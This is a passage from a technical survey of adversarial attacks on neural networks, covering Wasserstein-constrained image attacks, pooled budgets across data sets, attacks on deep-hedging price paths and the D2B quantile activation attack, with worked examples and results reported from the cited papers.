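In the four-pixel image, only the second row of the plan has any mass. Let the budget be 0.3, and suppose a gradient step changes that row from (0, 1, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0.6, 0.8). The costs of moving mass from the second pixel are (1, 0, 1, 2).

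| Price $\lambda$ | Row after subtracting $\lambda C$ | Row after simplex projection | Transport cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 1, 0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0.53, 0.13, 0.33) | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | (−0.5, 1, 0.1, −0.2) | (0, 0.95, 0.05, 0) | 0.05 |
| 0.25 | (−0.25, 1, 0.35, 0.3) | (0, 0.78, 0.13, 0.08) | 0.30 |

Without a penalty on transport, the plan far exceeds the budget. With a penalty of 0.5, it uses only a sixth of the budget, and with a penalty of 0.25, it uses the budget exactly. The last pixel had a larger gradient than the third but ends up with less mass because it is twice as far away.

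On a real image, the search for the Lagrange multiplier starts between 0 and an upper limit that Wu and colleagues derived from $G$, $x$ and $C$. With normalised gradients, this limit is usually between 2 and 3, so about 15 halvings of the interval locate the multiplier to within 0.0001.

### A much stronger attack

The table gives percentage accuracy under attack, with each projected Sinkhorn attack run at two values of $\gamma$. A dash means the computation failed. The ImageNet results come from only 100 images, of which the network classified 72% correctly without an attack.

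| Data set and radius | Sinkhorn, larger $\gamma$ | Sinkhorn, smaller $\gamma$ | Dual projection | Frank–Wolfe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 96.5 | 95.2 | 63.4 | 67.5 |
| MNIST, 0.5 | 40.1 | – | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.001 | 93.0 | 89.9 | 30.3 | 33.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.005 | 85.7 | 65.6 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| ImageNet, 0.001 | 68.0 | 61.2 | 9.0 | 10.0 |
| ImageNet, 0.005 | 52.4 | 38.1 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

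On CIFAR-10, dual projection cut an undefended network's accuracy to 3.4% at a radius of 0.005. Wong and colleagues had cut it to 3% with a radius 20 times as large. Most of the network's apparent resistance came from the earlier projection method.

A comparison with ℓ1 attacks suggests that the lower figure is plausible. Moving one unit of mass has a transport cost of at least 1 and changes the image by at most two units, one where the mass leaves and one where it arrives, so a perturbation with transport cost $\delta$ has an ℓ1 norm of at most $2\delta$. For a CIFAR-10 image with an average pixel value of 0.5, a radius of 0.005 gives $\delta \approx 7.7$ and an ℓ1 norm of up to about 15. ℓ1 attacks limited to a norm of only 4 succeed on about 96% of images against a standard CIFAR-10 network. Wasserstein attacks are more constrained because they can't change an image's total brightness,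 but an accuracy of 65.6% would still have been surprisingly high.

### Computation per projection

The next table shows how each method's computation per round grows with the number of pixel values $n$ and the transport window's width $k$. It also gives the average number of rounds in Wu and colleagues' experiments.

| Method | Full plan | $k \times k$ windows | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected Sinkhorn | $O(n^2)$ | $O(nk^2)$ | 33–116 |
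| Dual projection | $O(n^2\log n)$ | $O(nk^2\log k)$ | 15 |
| Frank–Wolfe linear step | $O(n^2)$ | $O(nk^2)$ | 15 |

The logarithm comes from sorting each row for the simplex projection. On a P100 graphics processor, dual projection was five to seven times faster per round than projected Sinkhorn on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and about twice as fast on ImageNet, even though the sorting should make it slower. One reason is that projected Sinkhorn evaluates the Lambert function for every pixel, which took 26% to 32% of its time in a separate test. The Frank–Wolfe step was two to three times faster than dual projection. These ratios depend on the hardware, and on a different processor projected Sinkhorn was slightly faster per round than dual projection on ImageNet.

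Projected Sinkhorn also takes more rounds, which widens the gap in running time. On CIFAR-10 with the smaller $\gamma$, it took 79 rounds, so a complete dual projection would be roughly 25 to 35 times faster.

The attack is feasible on ImageNet only with local windows. Wu estimates that a full plan for one image would take 28.1 GB of memory, even if mass could not move between colour channels. With 5 × 5 windows, the plan has fewer than 4 million entries. Hu and colleagues point out that these windows prevent mass from moving more than two pixels horizontally or vertically, so the attack can't represent a larger shift of the picture.

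### Frank–Wolfe: a linear problem in place of the projection

The Frank–Wolfe method never leaves the permitted set, so it has nothing to project. At each iteration, it finds the permitted plan $\hat\Pi$ that would raise the loss most if the loss were linear. It then moves part of the way there:

$$\Pi^{t+1}=(1-\eta_t)\,\Pi^t+\eta_t\,\hat\Pi,\qquad \eta_t=\frac{2}{t+1}.$$

Because the permitted set is convex, the new plan is also permitted.

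A penalty on transport again separates the rows of the linear problem. For a given penalty, each pixel sends all its mass to the destination where the gradient minus the transport penalty is highest. But the correct penalty usually creates a tie. In the four-pixel image, let the gradients be (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8), with the same budget of 0.3. The best plan moves 0.3 of the mass to the third pixel, so the correct penalty is 0.6, which makes staying and moving equally good. Nothing moves if the penalty is slightly higher, and if it is slightly lower, all the mass moves and the total transport is 1, more than three times the budget.

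Wu and colleagues smooth out this jump with an entropy term, so that each pixel divides its mass among the destinations:

$$\hat\Pi_{ij}=x_i\,\frac{\exp\big((g_j-\lambda C_{ij})/\gamma\big)}{\sum_{l}\exp\big((g_l-\lambda C_{il})/\gamma\big)},$$

where $g_j$ is the gradient for pixel $j$. With $\gamma = 0.001$, a price of about 0.6008 now moves the required 0.3. The same bisection as before finds this price.

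Entropic regularization is less of a problem here than in projected Sinkhorn, because the approximation error in a linear problem shrinks exponentially as $\gamma$ falls, and a small $\gamma$ does not slow the bisection. In the results above, the attack was nearly as strong as PGD with dual projection and, unlike PGD, did not need a tuned step size. Wu and colleagues chose the step size for PGD from four values between 0.001 and 1.

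*Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (2025) studies Frank–Wolfe attacks under ordinary norms. It notes that the linear problem has an explicit solution for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ balls, and that most earlier attacks used only the basic version of the method. It found that more advanced versions did substantially better, especially under ℓ1 limits.

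### Keeping pixel values and total mass valid

A transport plan needs two images with the same total mass, and the altered image must stay in the image box. The first Wasserstein attacks did not handle these conditions properly.

Wong and colleagues defined the distance between images after scaling each to a total mass of 1. Hu and colleagues noticed that this distance ignores changes in overall brightness. They divided every pixel value in the MNIST test set by 30, which leaves the distance at zero, and a network trained to resist Wasserstein attacks misclassified 86% of the dimmed images. Wong and colleagues' attack did not change overall brightness, because it restored the original total mass after each projection. Hu and colleagues changed the definition to require both images to have the same total mass.

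Clipping pixel values to the image range can push an image past the Wasserstein limit. Moving 0.4 of mass to a pixel that already has 0.9 raises it to 1.3, and clipping it to 1 removes 0.3 of the mass. The two images then have different totals, so no transport plan connects them. Rescaling both to a total of 1 makes the distance computable again, but that distance may exceed the limit. Under a norm limit, however, clipping never makes a perturbation larger.

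Wong and colleagues clipped anyway, and rarely exceeded the limit because their attack often used less than half of it. When Hu and colleagues combined the original projection and clipping with stronger steps, the images exceeded the limit by 50% on average, and in some cases by more than 200%.

Their repair builds the pixel limit into the projection. After scaling, no pixel may receive more than 1 divided by the image's original total mass. This adds a multiplier for each pixel to the Sinkhorn updates, and that multiplier is positive only where the limit takes effect. The algorithm stops once the transport cost is within 1% of the budget and the total mass is within 1% of its correct value. An attack on the MNIST test set took 34 minutes with the original projection and 78 with the new one. Starting each new projection from the multipliers of the previous PGD step reduced the 78 minutes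 to 38.

Wu and colleagues instead ignore the upper pixel limit during the search, then correct the final plan by finding the closest one in which no pixel receives more than 1. This correction typically takes a few hundred rounds, too many to run at every step. On MNIST, with a radius of 0.5, it reduced the largest pixel value from 4.12 to 1.00003. The correction also weakens the attack, raising accuracy from 42.6% to 63.4% on MNIST with a radius of 0.1 and from 0.2% to 3.4% on CIFAR-10 with a radius of 0.005. The dual projection and Frank–Wolfe results in the table above include this correction, but the projected Sinkhorn results do not, so the comparison favours the older attack.

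Enforcing a limit only at the end can badly weaken an attack, as Shirian and colleagues found when they clipped finished ℓ1 perturbations. On an MNIST network trained against projected Sinkhorn, accuracy under the corrected Frank–Wolfe attack rose from 4.8% at a radius of 0.1 to 39.6% at a radius of 0.5. Without the correction, accuracy was below 1% at every radius, so the search must have ended at plans that the correction could not preserve.

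### Better steps with the Sinkhorn projection

Hu and colleagues also strengthened the gradient step. Wong and colleagues had used the sign of the gradient, with a step size based on pixel values. Hu and colleagues used the rescaled gradient instead and let a single pixel change by up to 6% of the image's total mass. They tested both changes on the MNIST network that Wong and colleagues had trained to resist Wasserstein attacks.

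| Attack | Accuracy, radius 0.13 | Accuracy, radius 0.26 | Accuracy, radius 0.64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | 94% | 91% | 83% |
| With larger steps | 88% | 69% | 12% |
| With larger steps and no sign | 39% | 8% | 1% |

Larger steps probably help by overcoming the effect of the entropy term. Dropping the sign makes sense because moving mass between two pixels helps the attack only if their gradients differ. If neighbouring pixels have gradients of 0.1 and 5, a sign step raises both by the same amount, so it doesn't favour moving mass from one to the other.

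Exact projection appears to strengthen the attack more than better steps do. Wu and colleagues also attacked a robust MNIST network released by Wong and colleagues, and dual projection reduced its accuracy to 1.1% with a radius of only 0.1. Judging by their descriptions, the two groups used the same network, but their experiments differed in other ways, so the size of the gap between their results is uncertain.

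### Training against transport attacks

Adversarial training with a weak projection made that network more resistant to one attack but more vulnerable to others. At a radius of 0.1, it classified 95.0% of images correctly under projected Sinkhorn. Under dual projection, it classified only 1.1% correctly, compared with 63.4% for an undefended network.

Training with Frank–Wolfe worked much better. On MNIST, the network Wu and colleagues trained this way was at least 59.7% accurate under all three attacks at a radius of 0.5, compared with 0.6% for the Sinkhorn-trained network. On CIFAR-10, at a radius of 0.005, the figures were 56.8% and 41.2%.

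Researchers adopted the Wasserstein limit partly because it fits natural changes such as small shifts, rotations and blur. So far, robustness to Wasserstein attacks has mostly not carried over to these changes. On CIFAR-10, the robust network that Hu and colleagues trained classified 69.5% of slightly blurred images correctly, compared with 35.1% for a standard network. But when they shifted the images by 20% of their width, the robust network scored 81.7% and the standard one 93.6%. They suggest that the limit allows too many kinds of change. In a real shift or blur, neighbouring pixels move in a coordinated way, whereas a transport plan can send each pixel's mass in a different direction. They considered requiring smoother movement, but the most direct measure of smoothness gives a non-convex constraint, which the projection can't easily include.

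Certified defences, which prove that no permitted perturbation changes the prediction, have also had limited success. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* (2023) applied Wasserstein PGD to time series, where mass moves along a line instead of a grid. It also tested Wasserstein smoothing, a certified defence that adds random noise to the transport plan. Smoothing recovered some accuracy against small perturbations but offered no reasonable defence against perturbations of size around 0.06.

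Much recent work on Wasserstein attacks moves probability between data points rather than brightness between pixels. Bertolace, Gatsis and Margellos (2025), in *Machine Learning Adversarial Attacks using Partial Sinkhorn Optimization*, argue that perturbing samples one at a time can miss structure in the whole distribution. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) divides each data point's probability among several candidate adversarial examples. *Evaluating Black-Box Vulnerabilities with Wasserstein-Constrained Data Perturbations* (2026) finds the distribution closest to the original data that meets chosen conditions on its average features. As in dual projection, the computation becomes a search over a few multipliers, one for each condition. The paper leaves high-resolution images to future work.

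## A limit on the average change across a data set

The image attacks described so far limit the change to each image separately. A limit on the average change across a data set instead lets the attacker change some images by more than the limit when the attack succeeds on others with less.

### The Wasserstein ball around a data set

One can treat a data set of $N$ labelled images as a probability distribution that gives each image a probability of $1/N$. The Wasserstein distance here measures the movement of probability between images, rather than of brightness between pixels as in the previous section. Each move contributes the amount of probability moved times $\|x - x'\|^p$, where $x$ and $x'$ are the two images and the power $p$ is called the order. The distance is the $p$-th root of the smallest total over all ways of turning one distribution into the other. A move that changes a label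 contributes an infinite amount, so labels stay fixed. The Wasserstein ball of radius $\varepsilon$ contains every distribution within distance $\varepsilon$ of the original.

Most attacks use a simpler condition. If the perturbation $\delta_i$ changes image $i$, the altered data set lies in the ball whenever

$$\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \|\delta_i\|^p\Big)^{1/p}\le\varepsilon .$$

The ball also contains distributions that split one image's probability among several altered versions, which this condition leaves out.

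Order 1 limits the mean size of the perturbations, and order 2 limits their root mean square. Higher orders give more weight to the largest perturbation. For two perturbations of sizes 1 and 2, the left side is 1.50 at order 1, 1.58 at order 2, 1.87 at order 10 and 1.99 at order 100. At order infinity it is the largest size, 2. No image may then change by more than $\varepsilon$, which is the usual per-input limit, so the attacker can again treat each image separately.

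### Two images and one budget

Suppose a data set has two images and a root-mean-square limit of $\varepsilon$. The squared sizes of the two perturbations may add up to at most $2\varepsilon^2$. The attacker can move both images by $\varepsilon$, or move one by $\sqrt2\,\varepsilon \approx 1.41\varepsilon$ and leave the other alone. Which choice causes more errors depends on how far each image is from the decision boundary:

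| Distances to the boundary | Both move by $\varepsilon$ | One moves by $\sqrt2\,\varepsilon$ | Best division |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.9\varepsilon$ and $0.9\varepsilon$ | 2 errors | 1 error | 2 errors |
| $1.2\varepsilon$ and $3\varepsilon$ | 0 errors | 1 error | 1 error |
| $0.5\varepsilon$ and $1.3\varepsilon$ | 1 error | 1 error | 2 errors |

In the last row, one image is close to the boundary, and neither simple choice is best. The close image needs only $0.25\varepsilon^2$ of the squared budget, which leaves enough for the other image, which needs $1.69\varepsilon^2$.

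*Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2020) identifies the attacker's problem with more images as a fractional knapsack problem. Each error uses an amount of the budget equal to the image's distance to the boundary raised to the power $p$. The best strategy is to start with the images closest to the boundary and continue until the budget runs out. For the last image, the attacker may move only part of its probability, which produces a fraction of an error.

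Under this strategy, the attacker turns every image closer to the boundary than some distance $c$ into an error and leaves the others unchanged. Accuracy under a pooled limit of $\varepsilon$ is therefore the same as ordinary robust accuracy at a larger per-input limit of $c$, apart from the one image that may be split. However, nobody can efficiently compute exact distances to the boundary for a large neural network, so attacks have to estimate them or follow gradients instead.

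### Dividing the budget by gradient size

Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, derived the best division for a small budget, when the loss is nearly linear around each image. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss for image $i$. Its dual norm $\|g_i\|_*$ is the most that the loss can rise per unit of change, and $h(g_i)$ is the direction of size 1 that achieves this rise. Under an ℓ∞ norm, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute gradient entries and the direction is their sign. The attack is

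$$\delta_i=\varepsilon\,h(g_i)\Big(\frac{\|g_i\|_*}{\Upsilon}\Big)^{q-1},\qquad \Upsilon=\Big(\frac1N\sum_i\|g_i\|_*^q\Big)^{1/q},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1 .$$

At order 2, $q$ is also 2, and each image changes in proportion to its gradient's dual norm. If two images have dual norms of 3 and 1, then $\Upsilon=\sqrt5\approx2.24$, and the division compares with the two simple choices as follows:

| Division | Sizes of the two changes | Average rise in a linear loss |
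|---|---|---|
| Equal | $\varepsilon$, $\varepsilon$ | $2.00\varepsilon$ |
| All on the first image | $1.41\varepsilon$, 0 | $2.12\varepsilon$ |
| In proportion to the gradient | $1.34\varepsilon$, $0.45\varepsilon$ | $2.24\varepsilon$ |

When the order is infinite, $q$ is 1 and the exponent is zero, so every image changes by $\varepsilon$ regardless of its gradient. With an ℓ∞ norm, FGSM is therefore a special case of the new attack, and PGD is a special case of its multi-step version.

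The multi-step version, W-PGD, recomputes the gradients and $\Upsilon$ before each step. At order 2, its projection computes the root mean square $d$ of all the perturbations, multiplies every perturbation by $\varepsilon/d$, and clips the images to the valid pixel range. Bai and colleagues pair each image with its own altered version instead of running a transport solver. An altered image could in principle be closer to some other original than to its own, and a solver would then find a matching with a smaller distance. The fixed pairing can therefore only overestimate the distance, so the result still satisfies the limit.

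The projection multiplies every change by a common factor, which takes little computation but isn't always exact. With an ℓ2 norm at order 2, rescaling gives the closest permitted point because the permitted set is one large ℓ2 ball over all the pixels of all the images. With an ℓ∞ norm, rescaling doesn't generally give the closest point. For a single image with two pixels, a limit of 0.3 and a proposed change of (0.6, 0.2), it gives (0.3, 0.1), while the closest permitted change is (0.3, 0.2).

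### Results on image classifiers

The loss matters even more here than under a per-input limit, because it also affects how the attack divides the budget among images. Cross-entropy can waste much of the budget on images that the model already misclassifies, as it can with the shared edge budget in graph attacks. Bai and colleagues therefore use a rectified DLR loss, which equals DLR while the model classifies an image correctly and zero once it doesn't. A misclassified image then has no gradient and receives no more of the budget.

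They tested the attack on CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench. The table gives average accuracy under attack, with a limit of 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2.

| Limit and attack | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|
| Per input, AutoAttack | 57.66% | 75.78% |
| Root mean square, W-PGD with cross-entropy | 61.32% | 74.62% |
| Root mean square, W-PGD with DLR | 79.00% | 78.69% |
| Root mean square, W-PGD with rectified DLR | 45.46% | 61.69% |

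Any attack that respects the per-input limit also respects the root-mean-square limit, so the true accuracy in the lower three rows can't be higher than in the first. The 79.00% for DLR therefore reflects a failure of the attack. Only the attack using the rectified loss exploited the looser limit, lowering accuracy by 12 to 14 points compared with AutoAttack.

The pooled limit also changed the ranking of the models. The model with the highest accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 70.69% to 55.17% under the pooled ℓ∞ limit. Another fell only from 66.11% to 59.34%, the highest pooled result on the list. The ranking can change because a pooled attack depends on how many images lie just beyond the usual limit of 8/255, which per-input accuracy at that limit does not measure.

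W-PGD falls short of the best possible attack. Bai and colleagues took 1,000 ImageNet images that a model classified correctly and used Carlini and Wagner's attack to find a small successful perturbation for each. The root mean square of these perturbations was 0.000711, or about 0.18/255. A perfect pooled attack with that budget would break all 1,000 images, but W-PGD broke 934. W-PGD took about 50 minutes and Carlini and Wagner's attack took 4.5 hours, although W-PGD ran on a newer processor.

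*Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* found a much larger shortfall. Its attack, WDA, collects candidate adversarial examples for each image and uses bisection to move each candidate back towards the original until it is only just misclassified. It then solves a linear program to choose which candidates to use within the budget. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with 84.59% clean accuracy, W-PGD at order 2 reduced accuracy to 46.71%. WDA lowered this to 31.42% by choosing from candidates that W-PGD had produced, some of them with four times the budget. The linear program has an optimal solution that splits the probability of at most one image, so almost all of the improvement comes from allocating the budget better.

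WDA can also search for nearby errors, which lowered accuracy to 25.19% at order 2 and 12.89% at order 1. The published version of this search does not clip pixels to the valid range, so invalid images may account for some of the additional drop. At order infinity, where there is no budget to divide, AutoAttack lowered accuracy to 55.54%, compared with 58.54% for WDA with the search.

### Estimating accuracy without a full attack

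Bai and colleagues also estimate accuracy under attack from one gradient computation per image. Let $C$ be the model's average loss on images it classifies correctly and $W$ its average loss on images it misclassifies. If the classes are well separated, turning a correct image into an error raises its loss by roughly $W-C$. A small budget raises the average loss by about $\varepsilon\Upsilon$, so the attacker can turn at most about

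$$\frac{\varepsilon\Upsilon}{W-C}$$

of all images into errors. For example, suppose a model has 90% accuracy, $C=0.2$, $W=2.2$ and $\varepsilon\Upsilon=0.3$. The attack can then cause errors on at most about 15% of the images, which leaves an accuracy of at least 75%. An upper estimate comes from simply running the one-step attack.

Computing both estimates for 100 images under a per-input limit of 8/255 took 0.17 to 1.46 seconds, depending on the network, while AutoAttack took 175 to 2,369 seconds. The estimates can be close when the limit is small. For one model with an ℓ2 limit of 1/8, they put the share of clean accuracy that survives between 94.96% and 96.75%, and a 50-step PGD attack measured 96.49%.

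The lower estimate is guaranteed to be a lower bound only as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero. At $\varepsilon = 8/255$, it was above AutoAttack's result for some models, so it wasn't a lower bound for them. Bai and colleagues suggest comparing it with a version based on five attack steps. If the two differ a lot, the linear approximation is no longer accurate.

### Attacks on price paths

A pooled limit also makes sense where there is no attacker. *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging* (He, Sutter and Gonon, 2025) applies one to neural networks that manage financial risk. A bank that has sold an option may have to pay out if the share price rises, but it can offset this risk by trading other assets. In deep hedging, a network decides what to hold at each date and learns from simulated price paths. The simulation never matches the market exactly, so He and colleagues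 look for the data set of paths, near the simulated one, on which the network performs worst. They measure each path's perturbation by its largest change at any date, and combine these sizes across the data set using the condition given earlier.

They compare two algorithms:

- **WPGD** (Wasserstein projection gradient descent) works like W-PGD. It takes a step on every path, with sizes that depend on the gradients, then multiplies all the perturbations by a common factor if they exceed the limit. The published formula for this factor is $\max(1,\varepsilon/d)$, but a projection needs the minimum. The maximum would leave perturbations that are too large unchanged.
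- **WBPGD** (Wasserstein budget projection gradient descent) writes each perturbation as a budget times a direction, where every entry of the direction lies between −1 and 1. A budget of 0.1 and a direction of (1, −1, 0.5) give changes of (0.1, −0.1, 0.05). The algorithm computes separate gradients for the budget and the direction and updates each one, then projects the whole batch. It can therefore give a path more of the total without changing the shape of its perturbation.

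The two algorithms' first steps are identical, but later ones differ. He et al. tested both algorithms on a network trained with the Heston model, in which a share's price and its variance both move randomly. The attacker could change the price alone or both the price and the variance. The table gives the hedging loss, which averages the worst outcomes, so higher values mean a stronger attack.

| Attack | $\varepsilon=0$ | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
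|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price, WPGD | 1.928 | 1.964 | 2.437 | 4.515 | 7.541 |
| Price, WBPGD | 1.928 | 1.964 | 2.447 | 4.577 | 8.075 |
| Price and variance, WPGD | 1.928 | 1.965 | 2.439 | 4.480 | 7.468 |
| Price and variance, WBPGD | 1.928 | 1.966 | 2.466 | 4.590 | 7.739 |

WBPGD was at least as strong as WPGD in every test, but the difference was small until the limit reached 0.3. An attacker who may change both series can always leave the variance alone, so the best attack on both must be at least as strong as the best attack on the price alone. At 0.5, the attack on the price alone measured stronger, so the search on both series did not find the best attack.

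Some of these attacks barely change summary statistics. At a limit of 0.05, the loss rose by 11%, while the paths' autocorrelations, which measure how each path relates to its own past values, changed by less than 0.005.

Adversarial training helped most when data were scarce. With 5,000 training paths, attacking both series during training reduced the average loss on new paths from 6.21 to 2.86. With 100,000 paths, the loss was about 1.95 with or without the attack. The limit that worked best fell from 0.5 to 0.005 as the number of paths grew, which makes sense because a larger sample is closer to the distribution it came from. Adversarial training took about ten times as long as ordinary training.

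The results on real share prices are weaker evidence because they use a single price path for each of five companies from March 2020. Adversarial training improved all five results when the simulator had fixed parameters. When the simulator's parameters varied, adversarial training improved three results and made two slightly worse.

*Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025) similarly builds a training method for image classifiers on the order-2 limit and the first-order approximation of Bai and colleagues.

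### Linked images with separate limits

An attack can make each image's perturbation depend on other images in the data set while still limiting each perturbation separately. *Distributionally Adversarial Attack* (Zheng, Chen and Ren, 2019) maximises the average loss plus a term that rewards moving the whole distribution away from the original data. In one version of the attack, the step for each image combines its own gradient with the gradients of the other images in its batch, giving more weight to similar images, and includes a term that depends on the distances between the images. The attack then takes a sign step and clips each image to its own ℓ∞ box.

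If the weight of the extra term is zero or the batch contains only one image, the attack reduces to PGD. Otherwise, each step compares every pair of images in the batch, but the projection is still ordinary clipping. The limit applies to each image separately, although the name suggests that the images share one.

When each image has its own box, attacking every image optimally and separately gives the highest possible average loss. Linking the images can't raise that maximum, but it can help the search avoid poor local maxima. On the MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues, a single run of the linked attack reduced accuracy to about 90.5%, compared with 92.5% for PGD. With 50 restarts, the linked attack reduced accuracy to 88.56% on the version of the model kept for the public challenge. This was the best result on the leaderboard at the time, though later entries did better.

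### Could an attacker pool a budget?

Perturbations are usually limited so that nobody notices them, but a pooled limit does not ensure this, because a person looking at an altered image sees the change to that image, not the average over the data set. With 10,000 images and a root-mean-square ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, the squared changes can sum to $10{,}000\times(8/255)^2\approx9.8$. Replacing an image completely adds at most 1 to this sum, so the attacker could swap nine images for pictures of something else. Under an order-1 limit of 8/255, the attacker could swap 313.

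Bai and colleagues also assume that the attacker has perfect knowledge of both the network and the data distribution. Real inputs often arrive one at a time, and changing one now may leave too little of the total allowed change for an easier one later. The best strategy needs only a cut-off distance, however, which reduces this problem. An attacker could estimate the cut-off from earlier data and then decide about each input as it arrives.

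Some real-world limits apply to a total or an average. An attacker who sends thousands of malicious files may care only about how many get through, and may have a fixed amount of effort to divide among them. A monitoring system may check summary statistics of incoming data rather than each input, and the hedging results show how little these statistics can change during a damaging attack.

*Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) argues that defenders rarely know an attack's strength in advance and that it may vary between inputs. This supports training against a range of limits, which the paper does by drawing one at random for each input. The argument does not by itself support a pooled budget, since each input in that scheme still has its own limit.

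I find the average limit more convincing as a model of uncertain data than of an attacker who has to hide changes from people. Where both concerns apply, an evaluator could combine it with a limit on the change to each image, as Shirian and colleagues combined an ℓ1 limit with a limit on each coordinate. The attacker would still start with the errors that need the smallest changes, but could not cause any that need a change larger than the per-image limit.

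## Quantile limits and feature rules enforced by penalties

For the sets in the earlier sections, a computer can fairly quickly find the closest permitted input, or something near it. Nobody has found a quick projection for some other sets, such as those defined by limits on the values inside a network or by rules that link the columns of a table. For these sets, an attacker can instead add to the loss a penalty that grows as the input approaches or crosses the limit.

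### A limit measured in quantiles

A quantile limit on input features is a box constraint, like the cap that Biggio and colleagues put on keyword counts. The D2B attack in *Bounded Adversarial Attack on Deep Content Features* (Xu, Tao and Zhang, 2022) applies a quantile limit to activations, the numbers that a network's neurons compute between the image and the output. Neurons respond to shapes and local patterns, so a small change in activations should alter a picture's content only slightly, even if some pixels change a lot.

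An activation's quantile is the share of natural images that give the neuron that value or a lower one. The attacker estimates it by running the network on its training images. Let $C_i$ turn neuron $i$'s activation into a quantile, and let $y_i$ be its activation on the original image. If the limit allows a shift of $\varepsilon$, the altered image's activation must lie between

$$C_i^{-1}\big(\max(C_i(y_i)-\varepsilon,\,0)\big)\quad\text{and}\quad C_i^{-1}\big(\min(C_i(y_i)+\varepsilon,\,1)\big).$$

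Suppose a neuron's natural activations follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.05.

| Original activation | Its quantile | Permitted quantiles | Permitted activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.450 to 0.550 | −0.13 to 0.13 |
| 1.5 | 0.933 | 0.883 to 0.983 | 1.19 to 2.13 |
| 2 | 0.977 | 0.927 to 1 | 1.46 to the highest natural value |

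Natural values are dense around 0, so even a small change there shifts the quantile a lot. They are sparse in the tail, where the same quantile shift covers a much wider range of values.

Xu and colleagues first tried letting each neuron move by a fixed share of its full range. If a neuron's range is 0 to 1,000, a 10% limit allows a move of 100 in either direction, whether the values there are dense or sparse. The resulting images looked unnatural, but this version also enforced the limit by clipping, so the fixed share may not have been the cause. *D2B* (Xu, Tao and Zhang, 2020), an earlier version of the paper, compares the fixed and quantile limits more fairly by enforcing both with the same penalty. The quantile limit kept images closer to the originals on a standard similarity score. People also preferred its images, except at the smallest limits.

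### A box that pixels can't be clipped to

Each neuron has its own interval, fixed before the search starts, so together the intervals form a box in activation space. Clipping would give the exact projection onto this box if the attacker could set activations directly, but the attacker can change only pixels, and each pixel affects many neurons.

Suppose a single pixel value $p$ feeds two neurons, whose activations are $p$ and $2p$. Both activations are originally 0 and may range from −1 to 1. A gradient step to $p = 0.8$ gives the activations (0.8, 1.6), and clipping turns them into (0.8, 1). No pixel value produces that pair, because the first number requires $p = 0.8$ and the second $p = 0.5$. The closest permitted value is easy to find in this example; it is 0.5. With thousands of pixels and several non-linear layers, the permitted set of images can be non-convex, and finding the closest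 permitted image is hard.

Xu and colleagues tested two ways around this on an adversarially trained ResNet-152. One clips activations inside the network while computing the gradient. The other first selects activations that would fool the model, then searches for pixels that produce them. All three methods in the table had the same fixed-range limit.

| Method | Images within the limit | Average size of largest change, relative to limit | Success rate |
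|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier penalty | 97% | 91% | 25.8% |
| Activations first, then pixels | 0% | 204% | 21.9% |
| Clipped activations | 0% | 429% | 21.9% |

Clipping stops the gradient through a neuron that has crossed its limit, but the gradients through other neurons keep changing the pixels and can push that neuron further past the limit. The two-step method tends to choose combinations of activations that no image can produce.

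The attack also has to limit activations that all the information from the image must pass through. Otherwise, it can exploit a route around them, such as a residual network's shortcut connections. The limit works poorly just after a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and so hides changes among them. Xu and colleagues therefore look for a complete cut through the network where activations are roughly normally distributed. They call this a throttle plane, and in practice use three at once. The planes can belong to a different network from the one under attack.

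### The barrier loss and the step search

D2B adds a penalty for each neuron to the attack's loss. Let $r$ be the share of the permitted distance that the neuron's activation has used, so that $r = 1$ at the limit. The penalty is $k\,r^b$, with $k = 100{,}000$ and $b = 200$.

| Share used, $r$ | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 0.00007 | 3.5 | 13,400 | 100,000 | 1.7 billion |

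The polynomial penalty stays small over most of the neuron's interval, then rises steeply near the limit. The usual barrier in constrained optimisation is a logarithm, which becomes infinite at the limit and is undefined beyond it. A single pixel step can switch on an inactive neuron and carry later activations past their limits, where the polynomial still gives a gradient back towards the permitted range. A penalty that starts only at the limit would have no effect until an activation reached it, and a linear penalty that started slightly earlier converged more slowly than the polynomial and enforced the limit less well.

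Such a steep penalty makes the step size critical, since a small pixel change can shift an activation by many quantiles. D2B finds the step size by bisection, starting with the range from 0 to 255. It tries the middle value for a set number of iterations and lowers the upper end if any activation exceeds its limit. Otherwise it raises the lower end. If the penalty becomes too large to compute during the attack, the program returns to the last permitted image and shortens the step. The attack avoids a projection but needs several trial runs.

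### What people could see

Xu and colleagues tested how visible the changes were by showing people pairs of images, one real and one altered, for five seconds and asking which looked fake. Each of the 37 attack settings had 100 pairs, with three judgements per pair. If people can't tell the images apart, they mistake the altered one for the real one half the time.

On the adversarially trained ResNet-152, one setting of D2B succeeded on 97% of images, and people took the altered image for the real one in 36% of judgements. The basic iterative method, with a pixel limit of about 5/255, fooled people about as often but succeeded on only 37% of images. An attack that changes colours and textures succeeded on every image, but people took its images for real ones only 4% of the time. On an ordinarily trained ResNet-50, D2B had little advantage over the basic iterative method with small limits.

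A rate of 36% means people still identified the fake 64% of the time, so the changes were subtle but visible. In the same setting, the largest pixel change averaged 0.22, or about 56/255. Adversarial training usually covers much smaller changes, which probably explains why it gave so little protection. The quantile limit was also fairly loose. The largest shifts were between 0.26 and 0.35 on the three planes, so a neuron at its median could move to around its 80th percentile.

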